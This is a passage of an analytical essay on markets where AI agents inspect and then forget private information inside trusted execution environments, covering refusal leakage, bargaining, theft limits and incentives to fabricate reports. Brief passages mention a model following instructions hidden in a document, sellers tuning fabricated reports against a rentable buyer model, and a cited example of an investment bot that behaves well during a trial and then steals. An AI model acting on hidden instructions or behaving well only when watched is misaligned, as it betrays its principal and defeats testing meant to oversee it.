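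For problems too large or complex for cryptographic methods, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) propose in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible with Cryptography* that two parties who distrust each other give their private information to a model they both trust. The system restricts what the model can receive and output, controls where information can flow, and keeps nothing afterwards.

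An AI go-between suits information that someone has to read to judge, such as a business plan, a screenplay or a research report. But a model can misinterpret a document or follow instructions hidden in it, whereas the parties can make the chance of accepting a false proof as small as they like. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an obvious place to run the model. For a large dataset, a buyer might want both a proof of where the records came from and a model's assessment of whether they would help her.

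### What a refusal tells the principal

None of these methods hides the agent's decision, and the principal can learn from it. Suppose a report settles whether a certain claim is true, and she thinks the chance is 0.5. Her agent prefers good news. It buys the report with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. If the agent refuses, Bayes' rule gives the new probability that the claim is true:

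(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.11

The buyer has learned that the claim is probably false without paying anything. Erasing the report doesn't help the seller, because the buyer never needed to see it.

This can be worth a lot. Suppose she is planning a project that costs 40 and returns 100 if the claim is true. At first she expects to gain 10, so she plans to go ahead. After a refusal she would expect to lose about 29, so she cancels. Refusals happen 45 percent of the time, so avoiding that loss is worth about 13 per report on average. Knowing for certain whether the claim is true would be worth 20. She therefore gets almost two thirds of the possible benefit from reports she doesn't buy, and pays only for reports that mostly support her original plan.

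Much of this leak is due to the agent's poor judgement. A report that confirms the buyer's plan has no ex-post value to her, while one that refutes the claim saves her 40, so a better agent would buy the refutations. If an agent buys every report whose ex-post value is higher than its price, every report it refuses is worth at most its price. Knowing only that the agent refused a report can't help the buyer more, on average, than reading it would have, so the refusal is also worth no more than the price.

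That limit applies only to the decision the agent had in mind. In the example with two options, an agent that buys only the message "B" reveals that the message was "A" every time it refuses. This is worth nothing to a buyer who was going to pick A anyway, unless she can also choose how much to bet on A or sell the answer to someone else, in which case it could be worth a great deal.

A dishonest buyer could use repeated inspections to learn what a report says without paying for it. If the report names one of 1,000 compounds, she could tell her agent to buy only if the name is in the first half of her list, then try again with half of what remains. If she sets her spending limit below the price, the agent can never buy, so it has to signal the answer in some other way, such as by delaying its refusal. If she allows purchases, the first "Buy" ends the search and she pays, but she can ask about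 a few compounds at a time and learn something from each refusal. The market can prevent most of this by allowing one inspection per buyer and fixing the instructions the agent follows.

Several remedies make an honest buyer's refusals less informative, at some cost:

- **Hiding refusals.** The agent could report only what it bought, so that the principal can't tell a refusal from the absence of an offer. If a report is on offer half the time, whether or not the claim is true, silence moves her from 0.5 only to about 0.38.
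- **Refusing at random.** If the agent rejects half of the reports it would otherwise buy, a refusal also moves her to about 0.38. But she loses half of her purchases, so hiding refusals is better where it is possible.
- **Charging for inspection.** A small fee would pay the seller for what a refusal reveals and discourage repeated attempts. The buyer would again be paying for something before she knew its worth, though much less than the full price.
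- **Letting the agent act.** An agent that manages investments could use its own verdicts without reporting them. The principal might still infer them from what it did.

Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir points out that someone is much more likely to buy information confirming that Bigfoot exists than information denying it, so a purchase reveals the information's content. He wasn't sure how serious the problem is. His first impression was that it matters less for ideas, such as inventions and business plans, than for answers and proofs, because there are so many more possible ideas. He thought the problem was manageable when the organiser controls who receives which information, as when people use a market to train a model.

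This seems mostly right. A single "no" from an agent can fully answer a yes-or-no question, but it reveals almost nothing about how to build a new kind of battery. It may still reveal that a particular approach doesn't work, which can save an engineer years of research. The risk for ideas therefore depends on how much the metadata reveals. A refusal leaks very little if the idea is listed as "a battery design", but more if it is listed as "a sodium battery without cobalt".

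### What the buyer's questions tell everyone else

Information can also leak from the buyer to the sellers. In the Information Bazaar, the buyer's agent posts its question and spending limit on a bulletin board. A drug company that asks whether a certain compound damages the liver has told every seller what it is working on, and the limit suggests how important the project is. Follow-up questions would reveal more.

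In July 2026, Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, described a broader version of this problem in an essay on X. According to *Satya Nadella coins 'Reverse Information Paradox', flags AI risks* (Raj, 2026), he started from Arrow's paradox, in which the seller risks giving his knowledge away. In Nadella's version, that risk falls on the buyer of an AI service, who pays for the service and also has to supply proprietary knowledge to make the model useful. In a passage quoted in The Next Web's *Nadella says you pay for AI twice*, he adds that the AI company keeps learning about the buyer as she uses the service, while she finds out very little about what it has learned.

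Nadella was writing about companies that use AI models, not about markets for reports. He argued that knowledge escapes through what he called "exhaust": the prompts people write, the tools their agents use and especially the corrections people make when a model is wrong. He wanted companies to keep all of this inside a "trust boundary" that nothing crosses without consent, and to be able to switch between AI providers.

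The Next Web and Nolan (2026), in *Big Tech’s top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much*, both point out that Microsoft sells products for doing this. Nolan also quotes Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, who made a similar complaint and whose company also sells a remedy. Their commercial interest is a reason to doubt how urgent the problem is, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

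The name "reverse information paradox" is slightly misleading. Arrow's buyer can't value information she hasn't seen, whereas Nadella's customer knows her own secrets but can't see what the AI company keeps and learns from them. She is in the same position as the seller of a declined document, who has to trust what someone else says about logs and training data. A contract can forbid the company to train on her data, but she would have difficulty detecting a breach.

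A TEE can protect both sides. The buyer encrypts her question, and the program compares it with the sellers' documents without showing it to anyone. But sellers could no longer search their own passages, as they do in the Information Bazaar. They would have to deposit their whole catalogues in the TEE, which would give a successful attacker much more to steal. The seller also learns from a sale that somebody wanted his report on liver damage. The market could hide the buyer's name and pay sellers a monthly total, which would make it harder to connect a sale to a particular company.

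Nolan suggests that worries like Nadella's could push some companies towards open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A buyer who runs the model herself can keep her questions from the AI companies. But if her agent inspects offers on her own computers, sellers have to trust a machine that she can open.

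## How a binding promise to forget changes the bargain

A seller who can rely on the buyer's agent to forget can safely show it everything, but the two sides still have to agree on a price. Stephenson and colleagues modeled what that price would be if an inventor and an investor each sent an agent to negotiate inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). They also used the model to derive how valuable a secret can be before the hardware no longer protects it adequately.

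### Dividing the gain

Let ω be the value of the invention if the buyer invests in it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Only the seller knows ω. If the seller keeps the invention to himself, he can earn α₀ω from it, where α₀ is a fraction that is higher for an inventor with his own factory than for one who has only a notebook.

Without protection, he shows her nothing, because she could take whatever she saw. He keeps α₀ω and she gets 0.

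Inside the TEE, the program releases the invention and the payment only if both agents accept. If either refuses, the two sides are left with the same α₀ω and 0. A deal is worth ω in total, so it creates a gain of (1 − α₀)ω for them to divide.

Stephenson and colleagues assume that the agents reach the Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash. This is the division that makes the product of the two sides' gains as large as possible. If the buyer gains *x*, the seller gains (1 − α₀)ω − *x*, and the product is largest when these are equal. Each side therefore gets half of the gain, and the seller ends up with:

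α₀ω + (1 − α₀)ω/2 = ((1 + α₀)/2) × ω

His share, θ, is (1 + α₀)/2, and the price is θω. The table shows the results for an invention worth 0.8.

| α₀ | Seller without the TEE | Seller with the TEE | Buyer with the TEE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.04 |

The TEE is most valuable to a seller who can do little with the invention alone. It may help him less than the table suggests, because the model behind it leaves out other ways of getting paid. In Anton and Yao's model, for example, an inventor can reveal everything to a buyer and still get paid by threatening to tell the buyer's rival.

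Bargaining over the value also has different results from selling at a fixed price, as sellers do in the Information Bazaar. In the earlier example, a report was worth 30 with probability 0.3, 10 with probability 0.3, and otherwise nothing. A seller who charged just under 30 earned about 9 on average, but the reports worth 10 went unsold. If he has no use for the reports himself, α₀ is 0 and bargaining gives him half of whatever each is worth. Every useful report then sells, but he earns only 6 on average, so a seller who can insist on a fixed price may prefer to do so.

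The buyer might try to get more than half of the gain by giving her agent a small budget. Suppose α₀ is 0.5, the invention is worth 0.8, and the agent can spend only 0.45. The seller accepts because 0.45 is more than the 0.4 he can earn alone, and the buyer gains 0.35 instead of the 0.2 she would get with a full budget. But Stephenson and colleagues point out that the seller can respond by disclosing less. If he sells only a part worth 0.6, his share is 0.45, which the agent can pay in full, and he can earn another 0.1 from the part he keeps. He then gets 0.55 and she gets 0.15, less than she would have gained with a full budget. He can do this only if the invention can be divided.

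### How valuable a secret can be

To make theft harder, Stephenson and colleagues split the secret among several TEEs that belong to different companies. Any *k* of the companies can reconstruct it together, but a smaller group learns nothing about it.

Suppose that someone notices a breach of one TEE with probability *p*, and that each conspirator loses C if the theft comes to light. If the breaches are independent, the chance that nobody notices any of the *k* breaches is (1 − *p*)^*k*. Each conspirator then gets ω/*k*. The theft doesn't pay if this expected gain is no larger than the expected penalty:

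(1 − *p*)^*k* × ω/*k* ≤ (1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*) × C

Rearranging gives the largest value that is safe, Φ:

Φ = *k*(1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*)C / (1 − *p*)^*k*

If *p* is 0.5 and *k* is 3, the chance of escaping detection is 1/8, so Φ is 3 × (7/8) / (1/8) × C, or 21C. The preprint has the same formula for Φ, but the line before it uses *p*^*k* as the chance of getting caught. That is the chance that all *k* breaches are detected, when detecting one would be enough to expose the conspiracy. With the same numbers, using *p*^*k* would give a limit of only about 0.43C.

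The limit depends heavily on *p*. The table gives Φ as a multiple of C.

| Chance of noticing one breach | One company | Two companies | Three companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 21 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.47 | 1.1 |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.045 |

In their own estimate, Stephenson and colleagues use 0.005 and require three of five companies to conspire. They also assume that conspiracies are easier to notice than separate breaches, which raises the chance of getting caught from 1.5 to 4.4 percent. For C, they use a forecast of $15 billion in yearly revenue from TEE-based cloud services, a profit margin of 25 percent and a discount rate of 10 percent. This values the business at $37.5 billion, or $7.5 billion for each of the five companies. The largest safe secret is then worth about $1.03 billion. They describe their assumptions as "somewhat ad hoc".

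If the breaches are independent, the same calculation gives a limit of about $340 million. Even that assumption is optimistic, because many cloud companies rent out the same Intel and AMD processors. If one flaw opened all three TEEs and was no easier to notice than a single breach, the limit would be about $110 million.

The thief may also be an outsider with no cloud business to lose. If getting caught would cost him $10 million, and he can open all the machines with one attack and keep all the proceeds, the limit is only about $50,000. Stephenson and colleagues recommend "proof of cloud", a check that the machine is in a known data centre, to guard against attackers with physical access. This would help against some outsiders, but not against a dishonest data centre employee.

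Splitting the secret also doesn't protect it during inspection unless the model can run on split data, which is much slower. Otherwise the agent needs the whole document in one trusted execution environment, and a thief has to breach only that one.

Some of these researchers have a stake in the technology. Stephenson is a research partner at the blockchain investment firm Pantera Capital, according to Pantera's *Opportunities in AI and Crypto*. His co-author Andrew Miller is affiliated with Teleport and Flashbots. Flashbots runs blockchain software inside TEEs, according to the posts collected in its *trusted execution*. Christoph Schlegel and Xinyuan Sun wrote *Conditional Recall* and presented it in November 2024 as Flashbots researchers. These ties matter most for the inputs, since anyone can check the algebra. Nobody has measured how often people notice a breach, which largely determines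 whether the limit is a billion dollars or a few thousand.

### Disclosing part of a secret

If an invention is worth more than Φ, the seller can disclose a part worth Φ and keep the rest. Suppose the invention is worth 0.8, α₀ is 0.5 and Φ is 0.5. The buyer pays 0.375 for the disclosed part, and the seller earns another 0.15 from the rest. His total is 0.525, and she gains 0.125. Both do worse than with full disclosure but better than with none.

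In the model, the seller can divide the invention at any point, and each part is worth a proportional share of the whole. But a real invention may be worth very little without its last step, and a competent engineer may be able to guess that step from the others.

The seller could instead use cryptography to prove that the invention has certain properties. Stephenson and colleagues object that the buyer has to know which properties to ask about. They imagine a buyer who thinks she is getting a forklift. She asks for proof that it can lift 10,000 pounds and uses little petrol, gets the proof, pays, and receives an elephant. Proofs can also give away too much. During the Second World War, a rival nuclear programme could have saved a lot of work by learning only that the Manhattan Project had achieved a controlled chain reaction. An agent avoids both problems because it can read the whole invention,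 without having to choose which properties to ask about, and then forget what it learned.

### Agents that make mistakes

The results so far assume that the agents make no errors. Stephenson and colleagues next let the buyer's agent misjudge the correct price, θω, by a random amount that is equally likely to fall anywhere between −E and E. Two rules limit the effect of these errors. The seller's agent refuses any offer below θω, and the buyer caps her agent's budget at θ, the price of the most valuable invention possible.

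If ω is 0.8 and α₀ is 0.5, the correct price is 0.6 and the cap is 0.75. An agent that tries to overpay by 0.5 can pay only 0.75, so the buyer gains 0.05 instead of losing 0.3. The cap protects the buyer less when the invention is worth little. If ω is 0.2, the correct price is 0.15, but the agent can still pay 0.75.

Stephenson and colleagues calculate that the buyer gains (6 − 11θ)/24 on average when errors are as large as 2θ in either direction. This is positive if θ is less than 6/11 (about 0.545), which they regard as surprisingly robust. But θ is that low only if the seller can earn less than an eleventh of the invention's value by himself. If he can earn half of it (α₀ = 0.5), θ is 0.75 and the buyer loses about 0.09 on average.

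Errors that large are unrealistic, since they can exceed the value of any invention in the model. For errors up to θ, the same method gives an average gain of:

(1 − θ)/4 − E/4 + E²/(12θ)

The last term is the benefit of the cap. Stephenson and colleagues report that at θ = 0.6, the cap raises the largest error the buyer can tolerate from 0.4 to 0.6. At θ = 0.75, the cap raises this limit only from 0.25 to about 0.29, which is still large compared with the average correct price of 0.375.

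However, because the seller's agent refuses any offer below θω, even the smallest errors prevent half of all deals. In the example, the agent would turn down 0.59 for an invention that would otherwise earn the seller 0.4. A firm rule does discourage the buyer from making low offers on purpose, but a small tolerance would save many deals.

The buyer could also add a little to every offer. Stephenson and colleagues find that this benefits the buyer only if θ is below 0.5, which never happens in their model because the seller always gets more than half. But their calculation assumes very large errors. At θ = 0.75, a small addition does benefit the buyer if errors are below about 0.14, because it saves many deals at little cost.

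Errors of this type should be rare in practice, because the agent in the model already knows ω and ordinary software can multiply it by θ. A real agent is more likely to be wrong about ω itself.

Ideas can be hard to judge. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a system that reads two ideas for AI research and predicts which will work better. On unpublished ideas, it was right 63.6 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Newer models may do better, and *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes small models trained specifically for this task.

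People judging written ideas can also make errors that consistently favor one source. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) discusses a study in which ideas from language models scored 6.00 for effectiveness, and human ideas 4.83, before anyone had tried them. After researchers carried them out, the scores fell to 4.13 and 4.78. The language models' apparent lead disappeared, though the final difference isn't statistically significant when each idea counts as one data point.

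To see what such errors could cost, suppose an invention is equally likely to be worth 0.8 or 0.2, and the buyer's agent identifies its value correctly 64 percent of the time. As before, α₀ is 0.5.

| True value | Agent's estimate | Probability | Result | Buyer's gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.32 | Sale at 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.18 | Seller refuses 0.15 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.32 | Sale at 0.15 | 0.05 |
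| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.18 | Sale at 0.6 | −0.4 |

The buyer gains 0.008 on average, compared with 0.125 if her agent were always right. The seller's agent turns down offers that are too low and accepts ones that are too high, so the errors that remain all hurt the buyer. A budget cap can't help, because any cap low enough to stop the bad purchases would also stop the best ones.

This is a form of adverse selection. When the buyer's agent estimates 0.8, the invention is worth only 0.58 on average, which is less than the 0.6 that the seller of a good invention demands. A price of 0.5 would benefit both the buyer and the seller, since the seller can earn only 0.4 alone, but his agent's rule forbids it. A seller who understood how unreliable the buyer's agent is should therefore accept less than θω.

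The seller's agent can also make mistakes. In the model, it can only err by disclosing too little, which reduces the gain but never leaves the seller worse off than not taking part. Bottazzi and Park found an average disclosure score of 0.47 after a successful security check. If that score were the proportion of the value disclosed, the buyer and seller in the example would each gain about 0.09 instead of 0.2.

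### Paying before forgetting

In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun treat forgetting as a move in a game. They imagine a pill that erases chosen memories. A player can take it at most once, either before or after learning what she wants to forget. She can't recover the memory later, but she remembers taking the pill.

Game theorists describe what a player knows with information sets, which are groups of situations she can't tell apart when she has to act. They usually assume perfect recall, under which a player never forgets anything she knew or did. Taking the pill merges some of her information sets, so she has to act the same way in situations she could previously distinguish.

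The other players can see her take the pill. This is essential, because it affects payoffs only by changing what people do. If a seller couldn't tell whether the buyer had forgotten, he would have to assume she hadn't.

She also needs a reason to take it. By the time she is supposed to forget the information, she already has it. Schlegel and Sun solve this by fixing the order of the sale:

1. The buyer pays the full price into escrow, which means that a third party holds the money.
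2. The seller discloses the information, and the buyer inspects it.
3. If she wants to keep it, the seller gets the money. Otherwise she takes the pill.
4. Once she has forgotten the information, she gets her money back.

Suppose the price is 10 and a report turns out to be worth either 30 or nothing to the buyer. If it is worth 30, she chooses to keep it and give up the 10. If it is worthless, she chooses to forget it and get the 10 back.

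Changing the order removes her reason to be honest. If she inspected the report before paying, she could leave with a report worth 30 without paying for it. If she got the refund before forgetting, she would have both the report and her money. The deposit also has to cover the full price. With a deposit of only 4, she could claim not to want the valuable report, refuse the pill, and in effect buy the report for 4.

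In a TEE, one program can hold the money, erase the report and issue the refund, so it is easy to ensure that the erasure comes before the refund. If a bank or another separate service holds the money, that service should wait for signed confirmation of the erasure before issuing the refund.

Schlegel and Sun illustrate the scheme with a spy who wants to sell the Soviet KGB a list of American agents. The KGB pays through an intermediary and keeps him in custody while it checks the names. If it rejects the list, its officers take the amnesia pill, he arranges the refund, and they let him go. In practice, every officer who had seen the list would have to take the pill, and checking the names would leave notes and witnesses. A single instance of a language model is much easier to isolate than an intelligence service.

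A buyer may need to forget information even if it is useless to her. Schlegel and Sun describe a message that doesn't affect the buyer's decision but is valuable to a third party. Without a pill that makes her forget the message, she could decline to buy it and then sell it herself.

The KGB could also require the spy to take the pill after a sale, so that he couldn't sell the list to anyone else. Both sides might agree to this, because exclusive information is often worth more. A company selling a report would find it harder to guarantee exclusivity, because erasing its agent's memory wouldn't remove the report from the company's files or its employees' minds.

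### When forgetting helps the person who forgets

Forgetting can be profitable even when nobody demands it. Schlegel and Sun give an example, based on one by Wei Dai, in which a shop sells one item a day to the same customer for two days. The customer values the item at the same amount on both days, and that amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

If the shopkeeper remembers the first day, he charges 0.3 at first. On the second day, he raises the price to 0.6 if the customer bought and leaves it at 0.3 otherwise. The customer expects this, so he buys on the first day only if he values the item at 0.6 or more. Over the two days, the shopkeeper earns 0.9 from such a customer and 0.3 from one whose value is between 0.3 and 0.6, for an average of 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.45. If he forgets the customer overnight, he charges 0.5 on both days, sells half the time and earns an average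 of 0.5 in total.

*The curse of knowledge* (Laussel, Long and Resende, 2020) reached a similar conclusion in a more general model. A monopolist earned more by charging everyone the same constant price than by using past purchases to recognise types of customer. A seller of information may therefore benefit from a market that prevents him from recognising repeat buyers, since they then have less reason to hold back purchases.

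Forgetting can also make an agent more trustworthy. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) describes an investment bot that gets a free trial before a customer gives it her money. If the bot knows when the trial is over, it can behave well until then and steal the money afterwards. The customer expects this, so she never uses the bot. If the bot can't tell the trial from real use, an attempt to steal is likely to expose it during the trial, so it behaves well in both and both sides benefit. An information market could test buyer agents similarly by mixing in planted documents that look like real offers.

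But an agent can also use forgetting to get a better deal at someone else's expense. In Schlegel and Sun's example of a carpet seller, a shopper takes a pill that makes her forget how long they have been haggling. She keeps repeating her offer of $4,000, and the seller, who had asked for $10,000, sees that waiting won't wear her down and gives in. This saves time, but it also means an agent that can forget at will may not accept the equal split in Stephenson and colleagues' model.

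### If someone else knows the secret

Stephenson and colleagues also assume that the buyer gets nothing without a deal. Suppose instead that her own staff are close to the same discovery, which would be worth 0.3 to her after the cost of finishing it. The invention is worth 0.8 and the seller could earn 0.4 alone, so a deal creates a gain of only 0.1. If they split that equally, he gets 0.45 and she gets 0.35, and the price falls from 0.6 to 0.45. Her agent will pay too much if she doesn't tell it about her staff's work.

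A second seller with the same invention would lower the price further. If each seller could still earn 0.4 alone, the buyer's agent could make them compete until the price was just above 0.4. To notice that the inventions were the same, the agent would have to remember one while it read the other, so the market couldn't erase each offer from the agent's memory before it opened the next.

The trusted execution environment (TEE) has one advantage over a non-disclosure agreement for a buyer with her own research project. If her agent declines the invention and her staff later make the same discovery, she can use the program's records to show that they never received the seller's version.

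## What inspection rewards in a seller, and what it cannot check

In Stephenson and colleagues' bargaining model, the invention already exists when bargaining begins. Many sellers of information, however, must decide how much work to do before they offer anything, and that decision depends on what buyer agents accept. Inspection encourages careful work only if an agent can tell it from careless or fabricated work by reading the result.

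### When careful work pays

Take an example with made-up numbers. A seller can spend *c* on an accurate report or nothing on a worthless one. The buyer agent accepts an accurate report with probability *a* and a worthless one with probability *b*, and pays *p* for whatever it accepts. The seller can expect to earn *ap* − *c* from careful work and *bp* from a worthless report, so careful work pays if:

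(*a* − *b*)*p* ≥ *c*

Suppose the price is 7, careful work costs 4, and the agent accepts 90 percent of accurate reports and 20 percent of worthless ones. Careful work then earns the seller 2.3 on average and a worthless report earns him 1.4, so he does the work. If he learns to invent plausible findings and the agent accepts half of them, a worthless report earns him 3.5 and he cheats. Cheating becomes more profitable than careful work once the agent accepts more than about a third of worthless reports.

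Without inspection, the agent can't tell the two reports apart, so *a* equals *b*. No price then makes careful work pay in a single sale. Economists call this moral hazard because the seller chooses the quality and the buyer can't see his choice. It differs from adverse selection, where the quality is already fixed.

The buyer can make up for a weak agent by paying more. If the agent accepts half of the worthless reports, the price must reach 10 for careful work to pay, compared with 5.71 if it accepts 20 percent. A second buyer has a similar effect, because the seller pays for the research only once. If two buyers each pay 7 and both their agents accept half of the worthless reports, careful work raises the seller's sales by 5.6, which covers its cost of 4.

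But if buyers use a model that anyone can rent, a seller with many customers can also afford to test invented reports on it until one passes. This raises *b* for every buyer whose agent runs on that model. The concern is realistic because researchers have already increased sales to AI shoppers just by rewording product descriptions.

Wolitzky (2026) studies a more general version of the problem in *Competition with Imperfectly Observed Offers*. Sellers can choose any level of quality, the price is fixed, and the buyer sees only a noisy signal of each seller's quality. In the best equilibrium for the buyer, all the sellers choose the same quality, so differences in their signals are due to luck. The buyer still has to buy from the seller with the highest signal, and in some cases refuse everyone if no signal is high enough, because otherwise the sellers would cut quality.

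A buyer agent should therefore keep rejecting reports that look poor, even if it has good reason to think every seller is honest. If it stopped checking after a long run of sound reports, sellers would have no reason to keep their reports sound.

In Wolitzky's model, competition allows more sales to go ahead. When there are more sellers, a poor product is less likely to have the highest signal, so the buyer can accept lower signals without tempting sellers to cheat. But if the signals are too noisy, nobody trades, however many sellers there are.

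These results assume that quality adds to the cost of each unit sold, as it does in car repairs. The cost of research is mostly fixed, and the seller pays it before he knows whether anyone will buy. Wolitzky notes that with fixed costs, quality must fall towards zero as the number of active sellers grows. In the example, if two sellers write equally good reports for a buyer who needs only one, each makes the sale half the time and earns 3.5 on average, which is less than the 4 he spent. More sellers will therefore improve an information market only if there are enough buyers to pay for their research.

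### Research that finds nothing new

Careful research can also go unsold, because a buyer agent that judges a report by its ex-post value will decline one that only confirms its principal's plan.

In the earlier example with two options, A pays with probability 0.6, so the message "A" is worth nothing to the buyer and the message "B" is worth 100. Suppose a seller charges 70 for "B". If he does the research, he finds that B is the option that pays in 40 percent of cases, so he earns 28 on average, minus the cost of the research. If he skips the research and always writes "B", he earns 70, because the agent can't tell an invented "B" from a true one. A buyer who believes him will pick B and expect a payoff of 100, but she will get only 40 on average, before subtracting the price of the message. She would have averaged 60 by picking A without buying the message.

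Here, inspection rewards sellers who fabricate findings more than sellers who do research. Fabrication is riskier in a longer report, which contains data and reasoning that an agent can check. But an honest seller can still sell only when his research finds something useful, while a dishonest one can fabricate a useful finding every time.

### What an agent can learn by reading

Economists classify goods by when buyers can judge them. Nelson (1970) distinguished search goods, such as clothes, which a buyer can judge before buying, from experience goods, such as wine, which she can judge only by using them. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, which she may be unable to judge even after using them. For example, a driver whose car works after a repair still doesn't know whether it needed all the new parts.

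Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, point out that economists use the term "credence good" in two ways. Some apply it to goods like a repair, where the buyer doesn't know what she needs but can see whether it worked. Others apply it to goods whose quality stays hidden, such as tuna caught without harming dolphins. A report based on an invented measurement can fit the second use, because the buyer may never find out where the number came from.

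Most reports have some features of each class. *The Economics of Consumer Information Acquisition* (1980) recommends classifying a good's attributes instead of the whole good, and Nelson, in *Advertising as Information*, likewise writes of search and experience "qualities". The table classifies the attributes of a report.

| Question about the report | When a buyer without an agent can tell | When a buyer agent can tell |
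| --- | --- | --- |
| Does it answer the principal's question? | After paying | Before paying |
| Does it repeat something she already has? | After paying | Before paying |
| Is it clear, and do its figures add up? | After paying | Before paying |
| Is its forecast right? | After the event | After the event |
| Did the author really make the measurement? | Perhaps never | Perhaps never |
| Did he leave out something important? | Perhaps never | Perhaps never |

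Inspection turns relevance, duplication and clarity into search attributes. This helps the buyer, since a report that fails on any of them is a waste of money even if every word is true. Inspection helps much less with the last three questions.

An agent can catch carelessly invented data. Suppose a report says that 20 people rated a product from 1 to 5 in whole numbers and gave it an average of 3.47. The ratings would have to total 69.4, but whole numbers can't add up to that. A seller who knows about this check, though, can have a language model generate 20 ratings, calculate their average, and write a convincing account of how the seller collected them, all in seconds.

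Inspection could make some reports less accurate. A seller with ten hours can use them to check his data or improve his summary. If buyer agents notice only the summary, he has a reason to spend less time on the data than he would without inspection.

A laboratory instrument could sign its readings, as an exchange can sign its prices. The agent could then verify that a reading came from the instrument, but not that the seller had tested the right sample.

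### True reports that leave something out

A seller can also mislead a buyer without writing anything false. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give an example in which someone states the probability of an event and earns the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual outcome. This score, measured in nats, is never above zero, and the higher the probability she gave that outcome, the closer it is to zero. If she gave it 0.9, she scores about −0.11 nats, and if she gave it 0.1, she scores about −2.30.

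Suppose a buyer initially gives a certain company a 0.1 probability of going bankrupt this year. A seller knows that the company has missed a loan payment, which would raise her estimate to 0.4. He also knows that the bank has agreed to wait, which would then lower it to 0.2. He can sell her a report with both facts or with only the missed payment.

In the text of their example, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh compare log 0.4 and log 0.2 with log 0.1. These differences measure the buyer's gain only if the event happens. Their own definition of ex-post value averages over both outcomes, using the probability she believes after reading. If she learns only about the missed payment, the value is:

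0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) ≈ 0.311

The same calculation with both facts uses 0.2 and 0.8 and gives about 0.044. To find what the partial report is really worth, we keep her forecast at 0.4 but use the probability based on both facts:

0.2 × ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.8 × ln(0.6/0.9) ≈ −0.047

| What the seller discloses | Her new forecast | Value as she judges it | Value judged by both facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
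| Only the missed payment | 0.4 | 0.311 | −0.047 |
| Both facts | 0.2 | 0.044 | 0.044 |

If each nat is worth 100 to the buyer, she will pay up to 31 for the partial report, which makes her forecast worse, but only about 4 for the full report, which improves it. An agent that reads better would not fix this, because hers has already valued each report correctly given what it contains.

A missing fact doesn't always make a report harmful. In Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's example, the bank agrees to wait in only a third of the cases with a missed payment, and in the other two thirds the chance of bankruptcy is 0.5. If sellers never mentioned the bank, 0.4 would be the right forecast on average, and the report would be worth 0.311.

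The harm comes from the seller mentioning the bank selectively. If the bank has refused to wait, a report with both facts is worth about 0.511 to the buyer, so he includes the refusal. If the bank has agreed to wait, he leaves that out. A buyer who understands this can treat his silence as evidence. If she is certain he knows the bank's decision, silence means the bank agreed, and she should forecast 0.2. If there is only an even chance that he knows, she should forecast 0.35.

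She can make this correction only if she knows that the bank's decision matters and has some idea how likely the seller is to know the decision. A buyer who has never dealt with corporate loans may not think of the bank. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose letting the agent buy more information, possibly from a different seller, before it decides.

### Refunds and bonds

A market can also adjust the seller's payment after the outcome is known. With a refund, the seller returns the price if the report turns out to be false. Unlike in Schlegel and Sun's scheme, the buyer keeps the report, because the refund compensates her for having relied on it.

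Suppose again that careful work costs 4, the price is 7, and the agent accepts 90 percent of accurate reports and half of the worthless ones. A refund makes careful work the more profitable choice if buyers later expose at least 35 percent of the worthless reports they bought.

A refund isn't enough to deter dishonest sellers if honest research often finds nothing that sells. In the example with two options, a seller who always writes "B" is right 40 percent of the time by luck, so with a refund he keeps the 70 in 40 percent of cases. An honest seller earns 70 just as often but has to pay for the research. The dishonest seller therefore needs to lose more than the refund when he is wrong.

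The seller can post a bond, which it forfeits along with the price if the report proves false. In the example with two options, if the research costs 4, a bond of about 6.70 makes honest research more profitable than guessing, because a seller who guesses loses the bond 60 percent of the time.

The bond has to be larger if buyers rarely expose false reports. In the example with a price of 7, if buyers expose only 10 percent of false reports, the seller needs to post a bond of at least 17. If accurate reports also look false 2 percent of the time, because of bad luck or a mistaken judge, the bond has to be about 31. If accurate reports look false 10 percent of the time, as often as false reports are exposed, no bond works, because the agent accepts more of the honest seller's reports and he would forfeit his bond more often than a dishonest one.

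Bonds also tie up the seller's money. At an interest rate of 10 percent, a deposit of 17 held for five years costs the seller about 10 in interest, which is more than the price of the report. A new seller may not have the money for the deposit.

Someone other than the buyer has to decide whether a report was false, because the buyer would get her money back by saying so. A court or an arbitrator can enforce the terms only if they are explicit and an outsider can check them. A report that a company will go bankrupt by December easily meets both conditions. For measurements, the market could choose one report in ten at random and pay a laboratory to repeat the work. If each repeat costs 4, this adds an average of 0.40 to the cost of each report. Buyers could also learn after the sale how accurate a measurement was, at least for the reports the laboratory checks.

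Neither refunds nor bonds prevent misleading omissions. The company did miss a loan payment, so the seller of the partial report has stated nothing false and keeps his money. A contract could require him to disclose every relevant fact he knows, but to enforce it, an arbitrator would have to find out what he knew when he wrote the report.

### Scoring rules

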